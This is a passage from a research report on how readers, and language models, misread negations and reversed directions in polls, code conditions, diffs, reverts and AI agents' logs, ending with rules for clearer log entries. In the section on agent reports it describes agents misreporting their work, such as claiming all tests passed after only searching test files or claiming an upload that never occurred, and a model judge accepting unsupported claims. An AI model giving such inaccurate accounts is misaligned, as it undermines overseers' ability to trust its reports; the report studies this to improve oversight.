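|---|---|---|
| Possible that it never happened | 22% | 1.1% |
| Not sure | 12% | 8% |
| Impossible that it never happened (1992), or certain that it happened (1994) | 65% | 91% |

If opinions didn't change between the polls, about 21% of the people in the 1992 poll gave the opposite of the answer they meant. Nearly all of them must have been certain that the Holocaust happened, because there were so few deniers to misunderstand the question. So roughly 23% of the people who were certain it happened (21 out of 91) answered backwards.

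Opinions may have changed a little between the two polls, because *Schindler's List* came out, new Holocaust museums opened, and people knew somewhat more about the Holocaust in 1994. The polling firm Gallup avoided this problem by asking half of a sample Roper's original question and the other half a clearer one. It also asked both halves a further question about their doubts. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Setting the Record Straight On a Holocaust-Denial Poll*, the true share of doubters was at most a fifth of what the flawed question had suggested.

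The same wording seems to confuse people more in some countries than in others. When pollsters used it in Britain, France and Germany, only 5% to 8% of people said that the Holocaust might not have happened, according to JTA's *Pollster Disavows Results of Ajcommittee Holocaust Survey*. A clearer translation might explain the French and German results, but it can't explain the British one.

Mystery Pollster's *The Perils of Double Negatives* (2006) describes a 2006 Gallup poll in which 64% of people opposed a bill that would prevent foreign companies from owning cargo operations at US seaports. Yet other polls had found overwhelming opposition to a deal that gave a Dubai company control of such operations. Both results could be right, since someone can object to one deal without wanting to ban every foreign owner, but Gallup suspected that the double negative had confused people. If so, verbs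 that reverse a sentence without a "not", such as "prevent" and "disable", can cause the same confusion.

Roper's 23% is a poor estimate of how often reviewers will misread `disable_backups=false`, because reviewers have more time than the people in these polls and more reason to get the answer right. But it shows that many ordinary adults can reverse the meaning of a double negative, even when they know the facts.

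### Confusion by accident and by design

Roper's staff did not mean to confuse respondents. Burns Roper, the firm's former chairman, explained that they had wanted to avoid wording that encouraged people to say yes, and the question got through the firm's review. A programmer who names a flag `disable_backups` probably doesn't mean to confuse anyone either, and may want a setting that people can leave out unless they need to turn backups off.

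Some companies use "dark patterns", which are designs that knowingly confuse or manipulate users. Luguri and Strahilevitz (2021), in *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*, told a representative sample of American consumers that they were already enrolled in an identity-theft protection plan, and varied what they had to do to decline it. People who faced mild dark patterns were more than twice as likely to stay enrolled as a control group, and those who faced aggressive ones were almost four times as likely. Less educated people were significantly more susceptible to the mild versions.

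These figures combine several tactics, and some people may have understood their choice but given up on declining. A second experiment in the same article tested tactics separately, and trick questions were among the most effective. Even that result probably overstates the risk in a log, because companies can test many wordings and keep the one that sells best, while whoever writes a log usually has no wish to mislead anyone.

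### "Disabled" margin at Robinhood

A reader can also misjudge what a setting does because its label is wrong. Robinhood, a US brokerage firm, told customers that they could "disable" margin (borrowing from the broker to buy investments). In 2021 FINRA, the US brokerage regulator, found that this was false, because some options trades could still trigger borrowing after a customer had disabled it.

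This is a record error about a switched-off state. A customer who saw that margin was disabled and concluded that the account couldn't borrow had read the screen correctly. The setting may even have been off, but the account could still borrow in ways the setting didn't control. An agent's log could contain the same error if the agent set `allow_trading=false` and reported "Trading disabled" while a second program could still place orders. To discover this, somebody would have to check what else can place orders, or try to place one.

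FINRA also found that Robinhood had shown some customers inaccurate negative cash balances. It fined the firm $57 million and ordered it to pay about $12.6 million to customers, the largest financial penalty in FINRA's history. But the penalty also covered system outages and the firm's careless approval of customers for options trading, so it doesn't show how seriously FINRA took the margin claim alone. Robinhood neither admitted nor denied the findings.

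### Negated conditions in code

Agents write a lot of code, and a person often has to approve it. The log may show the new code, but the reviewer still has to work out what it will do. That depends largely on conditions, the tests that decide which of two paths a program takes. A reviewer who misreads a condition as its opposite will predict the wrong path every time.

Ajami, Woodbridge and Feitelson, in *Syntax, Predicates, Idioms*, asked 220 professional programmers what short pieces of code would print. They presented the task as an online game with a countdown of 60 or 90 seconds and showed the right answer after each attempt. Many of the conditions tested whether a number was in one of three ranges, such as 0 to 10, 20 to 30 and 40 to 50. The programmers saw this test in several versions, including these four:

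| Condition, in words | Errors |
|---|---|
| In the first range, or the second, or the third | 8.2% |
| Between 0 and 50, and not in the first gap, and not in the second gap | 16.2% |
| Not below 0, and not in the first gap, and not in the second gap, and not above 50 | 18.2% |
| Not (below 0, or in the first gap, or in the second gap, or above 50) | 35.5% |

These conditions decided which of two digits the program printed, so almost any wrong answer was a reversal. Programmers got 23.2% of answers wrong across the three negated versions. They took only slightly longer on these than on the version without negation, and that difference could be chance. Only the largest of the three differences in error rate from the first row remains significant after correcting for the number of comparisons in the study.

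The last version produced the most errors, although it has only one "not", fewer than either of the other negated versions. That "not" applies to a list of four alternatives, and the reader has to work out that the number must match none of them. Errors can therefore depend more on what a "not" applies to than on how many there are.

Even people who give advice on negation can get it wrong. *Not Easy To Understand* (Baron, 2025) quotes an online guide that tells programmers to avoid negatives. The guide's sample code classifies something as not a Tesla if it lacks *any* of four qualities, such as being electric or fast, but the guide's English translation of the code requires it to lack *all* four.

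In Baron's first experiment, 205 professional developers read short Python conditions with two or three true-or-false variables. They took longer with one negation than with none, and longer still with two, but three took no longer than two. Baron and colleagues think the third negation added no time because all three variables then had a "not", and a regular pattern is easier to follow. Developers also took longer on false parts of a condition than on true ones.

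They seldom made mistakes, except on the two conditions with double negations. These were also the slowest:

- `not (not p and not q)`
- `not not p or not not q`

The two are equivalent. The second was faster although it has four negations and the first has three, probably because it's easy to see that `not not` cancels out.

The two studies' error rates probably differ because Ajami and colleagues used longer conditions, full of numbers, and put a countdown on the screen. Experienced programmers can evidently handle a simple "not" almost without error when they have time. This finding is reassuring for a reviewer of a short log line, but less so for one who has to approve a long condition before a deadline.

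Baron also chose variables with neutral names such as `is_green` and `is_circle`. An early draft used `is_summer` and `eating_ice_cream`, with "happy" as one possible output, but the researchers dropped it because people might have guessed the answer from the story. Reviewers can guess in the same way when they read code about something familiar. Most people expect backups to be on, for example, and Hansen and colleagues found that expectations about what code should do can mislead even experienced programmers.

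Neither of these experiments tested a negative name like `disable_backups`, but Baron's second one compared ways of writing the same condition, such as `!done`, where the exclamation mark means "not", and `notDone`, where the negative is part of the name. Baron and Feitelson found that complex combinations of different kinds of negation reduced accuracy among the 268 participants. `disable_backups=false` is such a combination, with one reversal in the name and another in the value, although "disable" is a verb and the participants saw conditions instead of settings. The researchers recommend positive forms where possible. For example, a programmer can check that a list isn't empty by writing `len > 0` ("the length is more than zero") instead of `len != 0` ("the length is not zero").

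Baron's third experiment suggests that approving code is harder than reading a log of what the code did. Its 362 participants worked out either the result of a condition for one given set of values or what the condition meant for any values. The second task took significantly longer and produced more errors, and conditions that combined "or" with a negation were especially hard. A reviewer reading a log usually knows the values, because the action has already happened, but one approving code has to consider values that nobody has tried yet.

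### Counting down, and other small traps

Programs use loops to repeat an instruction, for instance once for each item in a list. Loops usually count up from the first item, but some count down from the last. Ajami and colleagues found that programmers took 27% longer to understand loops that counted down and got 34.1% of them wrong, compared with 22.5% of loops that counted up.

The difference in errors is weak evidence that direction itself misleads people, because one of the two downward loops also stopped before the final item, while both upward loops in this comparison covered the whole list. Unusual limits caused errors even when the direction was normal. When an upward loop missed the first or last item, the error rate was 38.5%, and programmers answered as quickly as they did for ordinary loops.

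One possible explanation, from *Considerations and Pitfalls in Controlled Experiments on Code Comprehension* (2021), is that time reflects how difficult code is, while errors reflect how surprising it is. If so, a reviewer can misread an unexpected line without slowing down or finding it difficult.

Other researchers have studied "atoms of confusion", the smallest pieces of code that people misread. Gopstein and colleagues tested 19 candidates in the programming language C with 73 people and found 15 of them confusing. They later found these about once in every 23 lines of 14 popular software projects. In *Atoms of Confusion in Java*, Langhout and Aniche (2021) tested 14 of the candidates with 132 students, mostly in their first year. The students got 37% of answers wrong when the code contained an atom and 13% when plainer code did the same job. Seven of the atoms made a significant difference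 on their own.

None of the 14 atoms is simply a negation, so the study doesn't measure how often programmers miss a "not". But one atom has a close parallel in logs. The instruction `V1 = V2++` copies the value of `V2` to `V1` and then adds one to `V2`. Of the 31 answers to code with this kind of instruction, 17 were wrong, compared with 3 of 35 when the code did the same thing in two separate steps. Many of the wrong answers came from students who thought `V1` received the new value instead of the old one.

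Mistaking the old value for the new one makes a numeric answer wrong by one, but it reverses the meaning of a true/false setting. If an agent changes `disable_backups` from true to false and the log shows only "changed disable_backups (true)", a reader can't tell whether "true" is the value before or after the change.

### Diffs and reverts

Reviewers usually see an edit to code as a diff, which marks the lines that the edit removes with a minus and the lines it adds with a plus. None of the experiments above tested diffs, so the risk here is a matter of reasoning, not measurement. Here is a diff that turns backups on:

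```
- disable_backups=true
+ disable_backups=false
```

The minus sign marks the old setting and the plus sign marks the new one, regardless of whether backups are on or off. The reader has to remember that the first line, which has a minus, a "disable" and a "true", describes the old state. The line with the plus contains "false".

A diff is harder to interpret when it only removes a line, because the result then depends on the default, the value the program uses if nobody sets one. Suppose the default for `disable_backups` is false. Removing `disable_backups=true` turns backups on, while removing `disable_backups=false` changes nothing because that line matched the default. These two diffs form a minimal pair, yet backups are on after both. Anyone who counts reversals will conclude that the results are opposite and get one of them wrong.

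The signs in a diff also depend on which version is treated as the old one. If a tool compares the two versions in the wrong order, the plus and minus signs are swapped. The diff still looks sensible, as Deutsche Bank's reversed reports did, but a reviewer can spot the mistake by glancing at the current file.

Reverts add reversals one at a time. A revert is a new edit that undoes an earlier one, and Git, the program that most programmers use to keep track of edits, builds its title from the title of the edit it undoes. A history could look like this:

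1. `Disable nightly backups` (backups are now off)
2. `Revert "Disable nightly backups"` (on)
3. `Revert "Revert "Disable nightly backups""` (off)

The third title has three reversals, so backups are off. A reader who overlooks the second "revert" will think they are on. Newer versions of Git replace this title with `Reapply "Disable nightly backups"`, which is easier to follow because it has only one reversal.

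A reader who counts correctly still learns only what these three edits did. Another file may also control the backups, or the program may not have restarted since the last edit and may still be using the old setting. Opening the current file spares the reader the pluses, minuses and reverts, but the reader still has to interpret `disable_backups=true`. The reader can confirm that the backups have stopped only by checking the running system.

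## What people miss in agent logs and agent-written reports

A reviewer who opens a diff usually knows which lines to look at, but someone reviewing everything an agent did has to find the important lines first. Several research teams have watched people do this or measured what agents' records contain. None seems to have studied polarity errors separately, for instance by reversing one log entry and counting how many readers noticed. They counted errors of every kind, so their results show how closely people review an agent's work but not how often reviewers mistake an action for its opposite.

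### Three studies of one agent's display

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm. All three used Magentic-UI, a system whose agent browses websites, runs code and handles files. Its display shows the agent's plan, a line of text for each action, summaries of groups of actions, screenshots and a final answer. The display mixes an action log with an agent report, because it lists the actions but describes them in the agent's words.

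In the first study, people ran three tasks at once and could correct the agent along the way. Leaving out attempts that ran out of time or hit technical problems, the final results were wrong in:

- 1 of 9 attempts to add a pizza to an online basket
- 5 of 10 attempts to save a website's tuna appetisers to a file
- 10 of 12 attempts to work out what a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium

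The one wrong pizza order came from an error in the log. A participant had added garlic puffs and fries to the order, and the log listed three items as added. The participant believed it, but the basket contained only two, so "added" had the wrong polarity for the missing item. The participant could have caught the error by checking the basket, but not by reading the log more carefully.

In the aquarium task, the agent often couldn't find the price for a child and estimated it instead. This happened to six participants. Three of them noticed, but none of those three got the right answer. Another participant saw that the agent wasn't using the official website but decided, "I'm just gonna trust it."

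These counts measure the person and the agent together, so they include errors that people noticed but couldn't fix. How people reviewed the work is more informative. Many looked mainly at the final result, or checked further only if something in it seemed unlikely. That can catch an absurd price, but it may miss that an agent sold 500 shares instead of buying them, because the final message can look normal.

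In the second study, the researchers made three kinds of summary by hand and asked people whether an agent's finished answer was correct. Eight of the 12 participants had also taken part in the first study. People recognised 39% of the wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a short text linked to evidence, and 65% with a checklist of what the answer had to satisfy and what the agent had assumed. They saw each kind of summary with different tasks, which may explain some of the difference.

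People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable. A process can easily seem reasonable even when one of its actions is reversed. For example, a flowchart step called "update the backup setting" would look the same whether the agent turned backups on or off.

The third study tested a new display that added the checklist to the ordinary record and linked each item to its evidence. Twelve new participants judged two right answers and two wrong ones with each display. The counts in this table follow from the averages that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues published.

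| | Ordinary display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers that people accepted | 11 of 24 | 11 of 24 |
| Correct answers that people rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Average time to recognise a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

Overall accuracy rose from 73% to 77%, which the researchers don't consider a meaningful gain. The first two rows show that the whole gain came from correct answers. People accepted exactly as many wrong answers as before and were more confident about them. With so few people, the gain in speed could be chance, and the rise in confidence is barely distinguishable from chance.

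The checklist may have caused some of the extra confidence. The researchers filled it in from the agent's own account, so any requirement the agent wrongly recorded as met got a green tick. A tick beside "backups are on" would likewise make an error in the record look like the result of a check.

### Why VibeTrace users did better

*From Watching to Steering* (Yan, Lei and colleagues, November 2026) reports a more encouraging result. The study tested VibeTrace, which draws a coding agent's actions as a branching diagram and marks failed actions in red. Twenty people with experience of coding agents answered ten multiple-choice questions about extracts from real sessions, five using the diagram and five using the ordinary text log of OpenCode, the coding agent VibeTrace is built on. They got 95% right with the diagram and 76% with the text log, and took an average of 44 seconds per question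 with the diagram and 100 seconds with the log.

The two teams gave people different tasks. In the VibeTrace study, people answered multiple-choice questions, each about a particular extract. Some questions asked where an error was or what had caused it, so people knew there was one. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues asked only whether a result was correct, and people had to work out for themselves what might be wrong. Some of the evidence wasn't in the record, such as a price on a page the agent never opened.

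The errors probably differed as well. Marking failures in red helps people find failed actions, but most actions that do the opposite of what the user wanted don't fail. The call `set disable_backups=true` runs without an error message whether or not the user wanted backups off.

We also can't tell whether VibeTrace made people too confident, because Yan and colleagues report only accuracy and time. Their sample was larger, with 20 people rather than 12, but each person answered only five questions with each display.

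The two results are therefore compatible. Someone who knows that backups stopped on Tuesday and wants to find the action that stopped them is in much the same position as the VibeTrace participants. Someone doing a routine review who doesn't suspect a problem is closer to the participants who accepted 11 of 24 wrong answers.

### What reports leave out, and where they follow the plan

Many people never read the log. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich cite interviews in which 17 developers described spot checks and rules of thumb instead of full reviews. Developers who read an agent's summary instead don't necessarily trust it. The 12 developers Yan and colleagues interviewed before building VibeTrace doubted such summaries and preferred evidence of what the agent had done.

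The reports are also very short compared with the work. The median session that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied had 59 actions, and the median report contained four claims. Reports referred to about one action in eleven, so if agents picked actions to mention at random, a single reversed action would have about a 9% chance of appearing. Agents presumably mention important actions more often, so the chance may be higher for a deleted table than for a small change to a setting.

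An incomplete report is also a weak warning sign. Reports omitted only about 1.6 percentage points more of the work when developers later changed or removed the agent's code than when they kept it unchanged.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also asked whether a report describes what the agent did or what it had planned to do. They reduced each plan, log and report to a sequence of action types, such as "read", "write" and "execute", and compared the sequences:

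repair index = share of the report's steps that appear in order in the plan − share that appear in order in the log

Suppose an agent plans to read some code, edit it and run the tests. It does only the first two but reports all three. All three reported steps appear in the plan and two of them appear in the log, so the index is 1 − 2/3, or +1/3. A positive index means the report is closer to the plan than to what the agent did.

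Across 2,327 sessions, the median index was exactly zero, so reports were not generally closer to the plan than to the log. But the index rose as agents departed further from their plans, with a correlation of 0.55. In the sessions with the largest departures, reports were typically closer to the abandoned plan than to the log.

Part of that rise comes from how the index is defined. If an agent carries out every planned step in order, the log contains the whole plan, so anything in the report that matches the plan also matches the log. The index can therefore be positive only when the agent has departed from the plan, and some of the correlation would appear even if agents wrote every report in the same way. The researchers checked that the lengths of the plan, log and report didn't explain the result, but that check doesn't remove this problem.

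The action types also leave out direction. Turning backups on and turning them off would be the same type of action, so the study can't show whether agents make their reports match the plan by stating the opposite of what they did. If they do, the report will strengthen any false expectation the plan created.

Some of the reports did claim things that hadn't happened. One agent reported that all tests passed when it had only searched the test files. Another reported uploading its changes to a shared repository, but the log contained no upload and ended with a command that only displays the state of the files.

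### Checking that something did not happen

The reports also contained 1,075 claims that an agent had not done something. To confirm a claim like "I did not modify the config", a reader has to check the whole log, because a single entry can prove it false.

A partial check is therefore much weaker support for a denial, such as a report that the agent never modified the config. Suppose one of a session's 59 actions did modify it. A reviewer who reads 30 of the 59 at random has a 49% chance (29/59) of missing the change. In a session with thousands of actions, a reviewer who reads 30 would almost certainly miss it.

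Searching the log for the file's name is faster, but it can miss changes made by commands that don't name the file, such as one that reformats every file in a folder, runs an installation script or hands part of the work to a second agent. The search also finds entries where the agent only read the file.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's rule is that no log entry may touch the file. Taken literally, this rejects an agent's honest denial of changing the config if the agent opened the file just to read it. It also accepts a false denial if the agent ran a script that changed the config without naming the file.

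Reading a whole log can show that an agent didn't do something only if the log is complete. In logic, "negation as failure" means treating a statement as false because it can't be proved true. *Not What You Meant* (Bao, Mensfelt and colleagues, 2026) compares this to the presumption of innocence, where a defendant stays innocent if every attempt to prove guilt fails. A reviewer reasons the same way when they find no edit to the config in the log and conclude that there wasn't one. That conclusion is sound if the log records every action that could have changed the file, but not if it leaves out the arguments of tool calls or the work of a second agent.

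A reviewer can compare the config with an earlier copy instead of searching the log. If the two are identical, the file is as the user left it, which is usually what matters. But the agent may have changed the file and then changed it back, in which case "I did not modify the config" is false even though the file ended up as the user wanted.

### When a model judges the claims

Reviewers can have a language model read the log and return a summary or a verdict. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich did this for claims their matching rules couldn't settle. To check 99 of the verdicts, they had a coder judge the same claims by hand without seeing the model's decisions.

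| | Model accepted the claim | Model rejected the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Hand coder found support in the log | 29 | 7 |
| Hand coder found no support | 37 | 26 |

The model accepted 37 of the 63 unsupported claims (59%), and only 29 of the 66 claims it accepted had support. These rates don't apply to agents' claims in general, because the rules had already dealt with the easier ones and the researchers chose the sample to cover each kind of verdict. The researchers considered the model too lenient and drew no conclusions from its verdicts.

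The table doesn't separate denials from other claims, so the model may have been better or worse at judging denials such as "I did not modify the config". Its leniency matters either way, because a reviewer who receives a wrong approval has no reason to look at the log, whereas a wrong rejection will probably lead them to look and find the mistake.

### How language models handle "not"

A model that reviews logs also has to interpret the negatives in them correctly. In 2026, researchers got very different results depending on the task they gave models.

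*How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (Yoon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on pairs of questions such as "What is the capital of Spain?" and "What is not the capital of Spain?" Any city except Madrid is a correct answer to the second. When Claude Sonnet 5 answered the first question correctly, it gave the same answer to the second in 40% of cases. The rate was 52% for GPT-5.6 Luna and ranged from 37% to 71% for the six models with publicly downloadable weights.

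The open models repeated the original answer more often when they had been more confident of it. Yoon and colleagues examined the internal workings of four of these models and found that "not" did weaken the original answer, but sometimes too little to change the output. *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) describes a similar pattern. Most of the models in that paper were almost perfect on affirmative prompts, and all were significantly worse on negated ones, even though "not" consistently shifted their preferences.

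"What is not the capital of Spain?" is a strange question, and a person might well assume the "not" was a mistake and ignore it. Some of the models' answers could reflect the same kind of correction, which is just as risky when a model reviews a log.

The strongest models did far better when given a precise definition of "not". Bao and colleagues wrote logic puzzles whose answers depend on the meaning of "not", and told the models which interpretation to use. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol solved every puzzle. OpenAI's older o4-mini solved 95%, while three open models scored between 31% and 74%, depending on the interpretation. The open models also often changed their answers when the researchers reordered the rules.

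Claude Sonnet 5 can follow complicated rules about negation without a mistake and still name Madrid when asked for a city that isn't Spain's capital. The instructions a reviewer gives a model may therefore matter a good deal, including whether they define "did not modify".

The task most like checking a claim against a log comes from Doan, Hiraoka and colleagues (2026), in *Polarity Composition Hypothesis*. They gave small open models one or three statements, such as "John did not visit PlaceA", followed by a claim such as "John visited PlaceA". The model had to answer that the claim was true, false or impossible to determine. If a statement and the claim are about the same event, the answer follows from multiplying their polarities:

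(polarity of the statement) × (polarity of the claim) = +1 if the claim is true, −1 if it is false

Here the statement is negative and the claim is affirmative, so the product is −1 and the claim is false. If both are negative, the product is +1 and the claim is true. When required to pick the relevant statement out of three, Qwen3-8B was right 99% of the time and Phi-4 Mini 89%. But the researchers chose these two models for doing well in earlier tests. Four of the seven models they tried were right less than 60% of the time when the statement and the claim were about different events.

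In these puzzles, the claim that John visited PlaceA is impossible to determine if no statement mentions it. Log review is different because a complete log would record any edit to the config, so if it shows none, "I did not modify the config" is true. A model that applied the puzzle rule to logs would label such true denials impossible to determine.

The wording of the reviewer's question can also affect the answer. Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, asked 29 models yes-or-no questions about sentences containing words like "probably" and "might". Accuracy differed by up to 64 percentage points between questions with the same logical meaning, for example when "not correct" replaced "incorrect".

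Part of that gap may come from English, because "Is it not correct that…?" can sound like a request for agreement. "Did the agent not delete the table?" is also ambiguous, since a bare "yes" could mean either that the agent deleted it or that it didn't.

Many of the models also leaned towards "yes" or "no" regardless of the question. A model that always answers "yes" gets half the questions right if half of the correct answers are "yes", which hides the bias. Hasan and colleagues therefore scored each model separately on questions where "yes" was correct and questions where "no" was correct, and kept the lower score. Only 9 of the 29 models did better than chance.

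### Elkins and Chun's audit

Hasan and colleagues also repeat a more alarming result, that open models endorse prohibited actions 77% of the time when the prohibition is simple and 100% when it is more complicated. The figures come from an audit by Katherine Elkins and Jon Chun, first titled *When Prohibitions Become Permissions*. The revised version, *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (2026), keeps both figures but describes them as upper bounds.

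Researchers gave 16 models 14 moral dilemmas, such as whether a repairman should rob a store to pay for surgery his daughter needs. Each model had to agree or disagree with a proposal, either "He should rob the store" or "He should not rob the store". The researchers counted disagreement with "should not" as endorsing the robbery.

The 77% is the average for four small open models with one to four billion parameters. The same models endorsed the action 24% of the time with the affirmative wording. Endorsing it 77% of the time under "should not" means they agreed with the prohibition only 23% of the time. They therefore rejected about three-quarters of proposals in either wording, which suggests they were ignoring the "not" rather than approving of robbery. The 100% figure comes from proposals like "He should not save his daughter if it means he must rob the store", which change much more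 than the polarity.

Two people then read a sample of 198 responses from all the models. Of the 102 that the original scoring had counted as endorsements, 39 (38%) didn't endorse the action, and 25 of those contained reasoning against it. Using these readings, Elkins and Chun estimate that models supported the action 34% of the time under "should" and 26% under "should not", which would mean that adding a simple "not" didn't increase support.

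The audit is about moral judgements, and its authors point out that they didn't test whether models obey instructions, so it doesn't show how often an agent told "Don't delete the staging table" would delete it. A companion paper, *Syntactic Framing Fragility* (Elkins and Chun, 2026), covers 23 models and also identifies negative wording as the main source of inconsistent answers, but it uses the same agree-or-disagree scoring. Letting models reason first helped only some of them.

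Two smaller findings are more relevant to reviewing logs. In 26 of the 198 responses (13%), the model's reasoning contradicted its decision. Most of these responses came from the small open models. All the models had to state the decision before the reasoning. Someone who read only the decision would reach the opposite conclusion from someone who read only the reasoning.

Elkins and Chun also tried to replace the human readers with a model. GPT-4o mini was nearly as good as a person at recognising clear support or opposition, but it never used the categories for uncertainty or refusal. GPT-5 mini sorted every response into support or opposition. A model that reviews logs this way could answer "deleted" or "did not delete" even when the log doesn't show which is true.

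### Which models the studies cover

| Study | Date | Some of the models | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elkins and Chun (16 models) | January 2026, since revised | GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash | Judgements shifted with "should not", most of all in small open models |
| Hasan and colleagues | July 2026 | GPT-5.4-mini, mostly open models | 9 of 29 models did better than chance |
| Bao and colleagues | September 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 | No errors by these two when the prompt defined "not" |
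| Yoon and colleagues | October 2026 | GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 | Repeated the excluded answer in 52% and 40% of cases |
| Doan and colleagues | November 2026 | Qwen3-8B, Phi-4 Mini | 99% and 89% correct with three statements |

The newest models tested in these studies are Claude Sonnet 5 and the two versions of GPT-5.6. None of the studies appears to have tested GPT-6, Claude Fable or Gemini 4. Those models may handle negation better, and the perfect scores on the logic puzzles suggest that models can handle it when the instructions are clear. But the puzzles were short and self-contained, and none of the studies tested whether a model could tell which way an action went in a long agent log.

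## How to write an entry whose direction is hard to misread

A reviewer, whether a person or a language model, has to combine "disable" with "false" to know what `disable_backups=false` did. The scaffold could work this out once and print "Backups: on" instead. Evidence on negatives, cockpit instruments, trades and drug labels suggests eight rules for writing clearer entries. No study seems to have tested them on agents' logs, and some have much better support than others.

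| Rule | Error it should prevent | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| State what is now the case before what is not | Overlooking a "not" | Fair: people make more mistakes on negative sentences, though mostly when hurried |
| Give the state before and after | Guessing the result from a word like "sell" | Mostly logic: the word alone doesn't determine the result |
| Use one fixed verb per direction | Confusing similar words, or missing a synonym in a search | Weak: common practice, with little measurement |
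| Name whose point of view a sign takes | Reading the sign from the other party's side | Good for people who write records, thin for people who read them |
| Compute the net effect | Miscounting reversals | Fair: programmers and poll respondents often get double negatives wrong |
| Carry the direction in two forms | Missing one character or colour | Weak: it helps only readers who use both |
| List non-actions separately, with the scope of the check | Taking a partial search for proof | Mostly logic |
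| Flag a direction that departs from the request or plan | Seeing the direction one expects | Mixed: a cockpit arrow worked well, but alertness fades |

These rules apply to the line a person reads. The log should also keep the raw call, so that anyone who doubts the readable line can check it against the call.

### The resulting state comes first

Under these rules, the backup entry might begin "Backups: on (were off)". Someone who reads only the first two words still gets the right answer. The FDA prefers affirmative wording on drug labels for the same reason. The words in parentheses show whether anything changed. If backups were already on, the entry should read "Backups: on (no change)", so that nobody credits the agent with turning them on.

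Terraform, a tool from HashiCorp, already describes changes in much this way. Engineers write down the servers and databases they want, and Terraform works out what to change. HashiCorp's *JSON Output Format Overview* defines a plan format in which each change has a "before" value, an "after" value and one or more actions from a fixed set: no-op, create, read, update and delete. If Terraform has to replace a server, it lists both "delete" and "create" instead of the single word "replace", so a program that searches for "delete" finds every case in which something disappears.

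Terraform also marks values that it can't determine until it makes the change, because a blank could mean either "unknown" or "none". It separately lists differences between the saved state and what it now finds. An agent's log should likewise list cases where the "before" value doesn't match the last "after" value. Otherwise reviewers can mistake a change that a colleague made in between for the agent's.

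### Working out double negatives in advance

To print "Backups: on", a programmer has to write code that turns `disable_backups=false` into "on". Readers then don't have to do the conversion themselves, which they would sometimes get wrong. But there is a small risk that the programmer gets it backwards, and then every entry about backups will be wrong.

This is usually a good trade because the code has only two cases to test. The programmer can check the entry in a test system with backups off, then with backups on.

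Sometimes the software can't determine the net effect, for example when an agent removes one rule that denied a colleague access. The entry should then read "Deny rule: removed. Colleague's access: not checked."

### One word for each direction

Pilots and air traffic controllers have used fixed vocabularies for decades. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's radio manual, *CAP 413* (2026), defines "climb" as "climb and maintain" and "descend" as "descend and maintain". Controllers may use "recleared" for a new route but not for a change of height, where the word would not show whether to climb or descend.

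According to *Subtle Changes That Could Go Unnoticed*, an article from Malta's air accident investigators (BAAI), the UN's aviation agency adopted "affirm" as the radio word for "yes" in 2007 because "affirmative" ends like "negative", and a pilot on a noisy channel could mistake one for the other. The United States kept "affirmative", which is still in the FAA's *Pilot/Controller Glossary* (2026). BAAI gives no count of such mix-ups, so it's hard to tell how much the change helped.

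Logs contain many pairs of words that differ only at the start, such as "enabled" and "disabled" or "installed" and "uninstalled", and these have the same weakness in print. "On" and "off" avoid it. But missing a prefix on a page is different from missing a syllable on the radio, so the aviation rule is only a reason to test such pairs.

A fixed word also needs a single meaning. "Negative" in *CAP 413* can mean "no", "permission not granted", "that is not correct" or "not capable". Someone reading a log a month later can't ask which meaning was intended, as an unsure pilot can. If a table still exists, the log should distinguish "deletion refused" from "deletion failed" and "deletion not attempted".

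BAAI also explains the difference between "roger", which only acknowledges a message, and "wilco", which promises to comply. Tool replies need a similar distinction. When a broker's system returns "accepted", it has received the order, but the order may never be filled.

Terraform itself is less consistent in what it shows people. The forum thread *Terraform plan* reproduces the message "0 to add, 1 to change, 0 to destroy". The data attached to that message uses "remove" for the last count, and the plan format uses "delete" for the same action. A reviewer who searches for one of these three words will miss entries that use the other two.

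Trading codes are precise but hard for a newcomer to read. The FIX Trading Community, which maintains the FIX protocol, lists "buy minus" and "sell plus" among its codes for the side of an order. The "minus" and "plus" refer to price movements and don't reverse buying and selling. Another code, used for instruments with several parts, means "opposite", and a reader can't interpret it without the instrument's definition.

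FIX handles the ambiguity of "sell" well. A FIX Trading Community page describes a separate field that marks a trade as opening or closing a position. "Sell" with "open" is a short sale, and "sell" with "close" ends a long position. But one mark can't describe a purchase that closes a short position and opens a long one, so a log still needs to record the position before and after the trade.

### Whose minus sign?

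Company accounts show what can go wrong when a name and a sign both indicate a direction. In 2009 the United States began requiring public companies to file their accounts in XBRL, a format that attaches a standard label to each number so software can read it.

Suppose a company paid $437 million in interest. Printed accounts may show this as (437), with brackets instead of a minus sign, because interest reduces profit. In XBRL, the label "interest expense" already gives the direction, so the correct value is 437. If somebody copies the bracketed figure as −437, the company reports a negative expense, and a profit calculated from it is $874 million too high.

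The way software displays a number can make its sign easy to get wrong. XBRL International's *Positive and negative values* explains that a setting called a negated label tells software to show a stored 437 as (437). The data and the display then have opposite signs, though both are correct. According to XBRL US (2012), a non-profit body that supports the format, many first-time filers confused a number's value with its appearance.

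Such errors were very common at first. XBRL US's *Avoiding Common Errors in XBRL Creation* (2010) counted over 5,000 problems in about 1,400 filings. Compliance Week reported that wrong signs made up 64% of the errors covered in the group's white paper. *Does it add up?* (Debreceny, Farewell and colleagues, 2010) traced the errors it found mainly to mistakes about debits and credits, the two sides of an accounting entry. The SEC's *Staff Observations From Review of Interactive Data Financial Statements* (2011) describes companies that had filed negative revenue, and warns that nobody can check a sign from the displayed copy.

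These people were writing records. A person reading a log has to make the same conversion in reverse, so readers probably make the same mistake, but the counts don't measure that.

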